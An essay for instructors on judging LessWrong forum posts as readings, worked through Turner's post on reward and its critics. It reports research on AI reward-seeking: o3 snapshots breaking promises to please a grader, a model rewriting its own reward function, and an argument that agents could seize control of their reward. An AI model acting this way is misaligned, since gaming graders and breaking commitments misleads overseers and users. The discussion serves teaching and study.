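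The top posts don't necessarily get the closest examination, either. In January 2026 Raemon looked through the leading posts and their reviews and thought the posts needed more thorough attention. He extended the review stage and asked for in-depth reviews, especially critical ones, of the top ten or so. At least one person responded, by reviewing a post about regulation and recommending against it. Raemon would like authors to fix notable errors in response to the Review, but he acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as an error and how serious it is.

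A good objection may not change a post's ranking much. The post on AI control made the list of the year's best despite Wentworth's dissent. Critics also found many faults in Carlsmith's essays. One reread the whole series that contains *On Green* and concluded that it had some insights, but very few for its length, and that the message of *On Green* itself was neither well argued nor particularly useful. Carlsmith still had six posts in the top 50. Readers who liked the essays may have had better reasons than the critics did, but an instructor can't tell this from the ranking.

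### Votes for value, in a mixed field

Voters judge how important a post was, and a post can be important without being right. One reviewer gave a dialogue with Yudkowsky the maximum vote of 9 because his view might be right and reading him made the reviewer think harder, but explicitly declined to vouch that the view was correct. Another disagreed with a post's conclusion but valued the post as a reference for arguments that people need to understand.

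These are good reasons to assign a reading. Instructors often want the clearest statement of a position that many people hold, whether or not they agree with it themselves. But they shouldn't tell students that a post's arguments have survived scrutiny just because it won in the Annual Review.

The ranking also combines very different kinds of writing. Alignment posts from 2024 competed with essays on procrastination and on marriage as a form of insurance. Before an earlier Review, one user worried that AI posts would crowd out everything else because so many readers now came for AI, and often felt unable to judge the more technical ones. A team member replied that the team would probably present the AI results separately, but everyone would still vote on all the posts together.

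The user also noticed that this arrangement rewards tactical voting. With 500 points, a voter can give +1 to 250 posts on a subject they like and −1 to 250 posts on a subject they dislike. This raises each post in the first group by 2 relative to each post in the second, and the voter doesn't have to read any of them. Nobody has shown that people do this. Still, an instructor should compare an alignment post only with other alignment posts in the same year's results, because its overall rank depends partly on how many voters were interested in AI.

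### Polls, link counts and prediction markets

LessWrong users have tried other measures that could fill some of these gaps. The most promising for an instructor was a set of credence polls in January 2021, which LessWrong lists among the material for the Review of 2019's posts. Readers could assign a probability to each of 26 claims, which let them record whether they believed a claim separately from whether they admired the post.

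Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" suits this treatment. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-term future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one. A reader might think this 20 percent likely and still consider the post essential. If most readers gave a claim a probability between 40 and 60 percent, an instructor could present it as an open question. If half gave it 5 percent and half gave it 95, students would probably learn more from one advocate of each view.

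A poll of this kind still measures what LessWrong readers believe, and they could all be wrong. But it separates belief from admiration, so it is a pity that the idea didn't catch on. LessWrong's list of posts about the Review, which runs to February 2026, contains no later poll like it.

In December 2023 Raemon published a ranking of posts by pingbacks, which are links from other posts on the site. A high count means that writers keep needing to refer to a post, perhaps because it introduced a term that is now common. Students who go on to read more will keep meeting it too. But a link that refutes a post adds as much to the count as one that relies on it, and older posts have had longer to collect links. Academic citations have the same faults. An instructor can learn more than the count shows by opening a few recent links to see what people use the post for.

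Before the Review takes place, people can bet in prediction markets on whether a post will finish in the top 50. The price of a bet serves as an estimate of the probability. If a bet that pays 100 units costs 24, the estimated chance is about 24 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. LessWrong introduced these markets for posts with more than 100 karma, and displayed a post's karma in gold if its estimated chance was above half.

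In a play-money prediction market, people bet on whether "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024", an overview of the field that a teacher might assign, would make the review's top fifty. The probability opened at 14 percent and later stood at 24 percent. Only 1 percent of all posts make the list, but a post that was already popular should have much better odds. Apparently hardly anyone had traded, so a single small bet may account for the whole rise. Even with more trading, the market would only predict what voters will like. For a post from 2025 or 2026, an instructor would do better to read the comments.

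### How to use a placing

A place in the top 50 is good evidence that experienced LessWrong users still valued a post at least a year later. The post's ideas have probably become part of how people in the field talk, so students who know them will find other texts easier to follow. A top-50 place is weaker evidence that the argument is correct, and hardly any evidence that a beginner will understand it. *Embedded Agents*, for example, won the first Review, but one newcomer found the sequence it opens a confusing introduction to alignment.

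A post's exact rank matters little. There were 363 voters, and most voted on fewer than six posts, so a few people with heavy votes could easily move a post from 55th to 45th. An instructor choosing between posts ranked this close together should ignore the order and compare their reviews.

A low place in the final can still be a good result, since even the post in 196th place got further than 96 percent of the posts written that year. The post may be too specialised for many voters to feel able to judge it. If its original karma was very high, though, a low place suggests that readers' enthusiasm faded. The reviews may explain why, for example if newer work replaced the post or later events contradicted it. An instructor could still assign it as an example of what people believed at the time.

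A post missing from the results may be too new, since nothing written after 2024 has been through the Review yet. For older posts, absence usually means very little. About 86 percent of the posts from 2024 never got the two votes they needed for nomination, and many of those that did had no reviewer. Absence means more for a famous post that thousands of people read. Once it had been nominated, any one of them could have got it into the final by writing a few sentences, and if nobody did, they may not have found much use for it since.

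## Choosing and presenting one forum post: a worked example

How much vetting a post needs depends on what the instructor wants students to do with it. Supporters of the three views about forum posts disagree less than they seem to, because they have different uses in mind. People who insist on formal review are mostly worried about texts that students will believe. John Wentworth, who defended exploratory posts, wanted readers to help work out unfinished ideas. The Redwood researcher who listed ideas that colleagues regularly use was helping newcomers follow a conversation.

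### What the reading is for

If students are meant to believe a reading, as they would a textbook chapter, a competent person other than the author should have checked the main steps, and any corrections should be in the text that students read. Most students won't check the claims themselves, and some will repeat them for years.

A reading assigned because it is influential does not have to be correct. The instructor needs evidence that people in the field use the idea, and an accurate account of what they think of it now. Karma, links and Review placings are fairly direct evidence of influence, though poor evidence that a post is true.

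If students are going to test an argument, the instructor's own reading of it matters most and other people's approval least. The argument needs steps precise enough to attack, and it helps if a good critic has already attacked one. A flaw is also useful, as long as the instructor knows where it is.

### What Turner argues

An instructor might well consider Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and a numerical signal, the reward, is used to change the program so that it does more of what scored highly. Many people expected that a very capable AI trained this way would come to want the reward itself, and might seize control of whatever supplies it. Turner had believed something similar while writing a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

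His conceptual claim is that reward is a mechanism that strengthens some patterns of thought and behaviour, and that it doesn't tell an AI what is good. He also predicts that AIs trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. By his definition, a "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

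Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, which probably had to do with trash and cans. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button. It might even avoid pressing it, because that would train it to care about the button and put away less trash.

One objection is that training selects for AIs that get a lot of reward, so it should produce AIs that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care only about that. He also imagines an AI that gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Training then selects just as strongly for seeking red objects as for seeking reward, so reward-seekers have no advantage.

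### Votes, placing and links

An instructor can copy both karma totals from the top of the LessWrong page and note whether the post has a curation star. The totals need a date because they can change. They don't affect the decisions below, because better evidence of the post's popularity is available.

Turner's post finished fifth among the 168 posts in the final vote, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), where it appears as number 4 because the list starts from 0. Users wrote 5,330 posts in 2022. Of the 333 voters, the 121 with at least 1,000 karma cast 56 percent of the votes, so the result leans towards the opinions of established users.

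More than 150 later posts and comments link to it, including some from 2026. One of the linking posts, *Reward IS the Optimization Target* from September 2022, had a score of −2. The score could mean that its argument was poor or that readers disliked its conclusion, and an instructor would have to read the post to find out.

All this is strong evidence of influence, so a student who reads further on the forums will probably come across Turner's phrase. But an instructor can't tell from any of it whether the prediction is right.

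### The strongest objection

The Alignment Forum copy of *Reward is not the optimization target* has 89 comments, and several well-known alignment researchers joined the discussion. That is more expert attention than most conference papers get, but no editor settled the disagreements.

Paul Christiano made the most important objection. An AI that understands its situation could try to complete the task, or it could do whatever it expects to earn reward. The second policy earns more reward wherever the two differ, so he would usually expect training to select it over time.

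This objection applies to the red-object example, where reward and the goal always match. Christiano thought that an AI would plausibly learn to care about the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden added that even small mismatches could matter. An AI that people train by rating its answers can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like. If honest answers score 0.80 on average and answers tailored to the rater score 0.83, training will tend to favor the tailored ones.

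The best reply is about what the AI tries during training. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that an AI may come to care about the task early on, while doing the task is still what earns reward. If it can also foresee how training will change it, it may avoid actions that would make it care about reward, much as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug. Daniel Filan wrote out a story of this kind to understand Turner's view, but doubted the story. He argued that training in a complicated environment should also reward trying new things, and that an AI with that habit would be likely to find the actions that earn the most reward.

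So the dispute depends on what an AI learns first and how much it can influence its own training. Neither side had a decisive experiment in 2022, which makes the dispute a good one for students to debate.

Other critics had narrower complaints. Byrnes basically agreed with Turner but thought parts of the post read like claims about every possible reinforcement learner. He would have written that an AI "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. Richard Ngo thought Turner had stated his point far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than he supposed. Ngo also disliked the title, because the training algorithm and the trained AI can have different targets. In an appendix, Turner quotes passages from the research literature as examples of the mistake. Students could check which of the two targets each passage is about.

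Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger objected that the basic idea was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they had co-written. Van Merwijk accepted that the paper might not have communicated everything, since some people who had read it still made related mistakes. Turner replied that he was still explaining the idea every week. A referee would care about who had the idea first, but a teacher would care more about which text helps readers understand it.

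### No published version, and a published opponent

Turner doesn't seem to have made the post into a paper. An instructor who accepts only refereed work would find a journal article on the other side of the argument, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). It considers an AI that has to work out for itself what its reward is for. If people send a reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, the AI may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. Nothing it observes could prove this wrong, because people's satisfaction and the reward always occur together. The AI would then have a reason to take control of the reward.

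Turner's red-object example starts from the same fact, that training can't separate things that always occur together, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. Cohen and colleagues describe an AI that reasons about what the reward means, while Turner describes one that reward has shaped without the AI needing to think about reward. Peer review doesn't settle which description fits future systems better, so an instructor who let the journal's approval decide would be teaching one side of an open question as the answer.

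### Corrections and newer evidence

Turner has corrected the post twice. In November 2022 he withdrew a statement that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, because this isn't true in general of the training methods he had in mind, and he rewrote the passages that relied on it. In September 2023, more than a year after the post appeared, he added a note restricting it to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an AI's behaviour directly and don't have it plan with a learned model of the world. This partly answers Byrnes's complaint. Some sentences that Byrnes and Ngo quote in their comments are no longer in the post, which will puzzle students who look for them.

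The most important correction is in a follow-up that Turner published in December 2025, which students can find only in the long list of links below the original post. He had argued that an AI would learn to care about other things before it had any idea of reward. But language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner dropped the argument and said he now thought reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022. To his credit, he had admitted in the original that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

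He stood by the rest. He argued that when AI models cheat on tests, they are mostly finding unintended ways to do a task, which is different from wanting the reward signal. He also pointed to an experiment at Anthropic in which a model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Newer evidence makes the post harder to assign without a warning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task in which finishing meant breaking an explicit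 promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken the promise more often in the second case than in the first. Both snapshots broke it more often in the first case, and the difference was much larger for the late one. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model. Training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

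These results don't refute Turner's prediction as he worded it. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its actions, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner's prediction covers only AIs that value reward primarily and for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues also cite him for the point that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of reward. But a student who concluded from the post that trained AIs don't care what earns reward would be wrong about the late snapshot of o3.

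### A decision for each use

The post fails as a source of claims to believe. Its main prediction is disputed, its author has given up one of the supporting arguments, and students could easily read the post without learning either fact. They can safely believe its point that an AI trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward. Several of Turner's critics accepted this, and some complained that it was already well known. An instructor who wants to teach this point could assign the definition of reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues, who explain it in a few sentences and then discuss the recent evidence.

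The post easily qualifies as an influential idea. Turner's follow-up of December 2025 is the right companion, because students should learn what he thinks now as well as what he thought in 2022. The instructor should mention that other researchers thought they had already published the idea, so that students don't credit all of it to Turner.

Turner's post is best assigned as an argument to test, alongside Christiano's critical comment and Finnveden's short addition to it. Students could start with the red-object example and decide whether Turner's conclusion still holds if the AI gets the reward in 99 percent of the cases where it reaches the goal, and occasionally when it doesn't. A more advanced class could also read Cohen and colleagues and look for the assumption on which they disagree with Turner.

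The instructor still has to read the post and the exchange with Christiano in full. No signal on the page shows whether a particular class can follow the example about value iteration, a method that calculates how much future reward each situation leads to. The signals also don't show whether the instructor can explain why Turner thinks it doesn't apply to real AIs. An instructor who can't follow Turner's reply to Christiano should choose another post or invite somebody who can.

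### When a well-vetted text confuses its readers

A text can pass every test of quality and still be the wrong one to start with. The newcomer who found *Embedded Agency* confusing had started with it because it was at the top of the Alignment Forum's list of introductions, and didn't realise at first that there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences listed. They rightly called their experience "just one data point", but the recommendation came from experts and failed the kind of reader it was meant for.

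The evidence about Turner's post is more mixed. In a review, Olli Järviniemi recalled that after reading *Risks from Learned Optimization* he could repeat its terms without really understanding them. Some months later he read Turner's post "and then it clicked". He thought it helped that Turner didn't introduce four technical terms at once. He also found the post meandering, though he didn't know how to put the idea better himself. For him at least, the post taught the idea better than the paper, which courses at Princeton and Berkeley assign.

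Järviniemi later retracted his review. When asked why, he said he had felt unsure about the details of the algorithms and had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. He then restored the review with a warning that a casual reader might wrongly conclude that AIs are unlikely to behave as if they were seeking reward. He now considered various forms of such behaviour very likely. A careful reviewer could leave that impression by accident, so students may well get it from the post.

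Turner's own review supports this worry. He considered the post his most important of 2022 but wished he had written the lessons more plainly, and he thought that "in-group terminology" had limited its reach. Another critic later called the essay harmful because readers apply it far beyond the limits Turner set. An instructor can explain the vocabulary in a short glossary, but students also need an explicit warning against applying the essay too broadly.

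Beyond remarks like these, there seems to be very little published evidence about how well forum posts work in class or how students judge a text that nobody has refereed. Boaz Barak wrote about lessons from teaching his Harvard course, but his reading list had no forum posts. LessWrong reviewers are also unusual readers because they liked a subject enough to return to it a year later, so they would not include students who gave up on a post early.

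### A note to print beside the reading

Students should know a reading's status before they start, and two sentences are enough. For Turner's post, an instructor could print this:

> This 2022 forum post is influential but has not been peer reviewed. Its author narrowed its scope in 2023 and dropped one of its arguments in 2025, and researchers have since found that some AI models act on what they believe a grader rewards. The post is better read as an argument to test, together with Paul Christiano's comment beneath it, than cited as evidence that AI systems won't seek reward.

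The note deliberately leaves out the karma and the Review placing. Students who see that a post came fifth out of 168 may take this as a grade for correctness and be less inclined to look for the weak step.

This way of choosing and labelling a post draws on the evidence about each signal, but nobody appears to have tried it with a class. An instructor could quickly test part of it by asking students, before the discussion, to write down whether Turner claims that trained AIs will never seek reward. He doesn't, since he allows that they may care about it secondarily. If 8 students in a class of 24 answer yes, the note hasn't worked for a third of them, and the instructor should begin the session by going over what Turner predicted.
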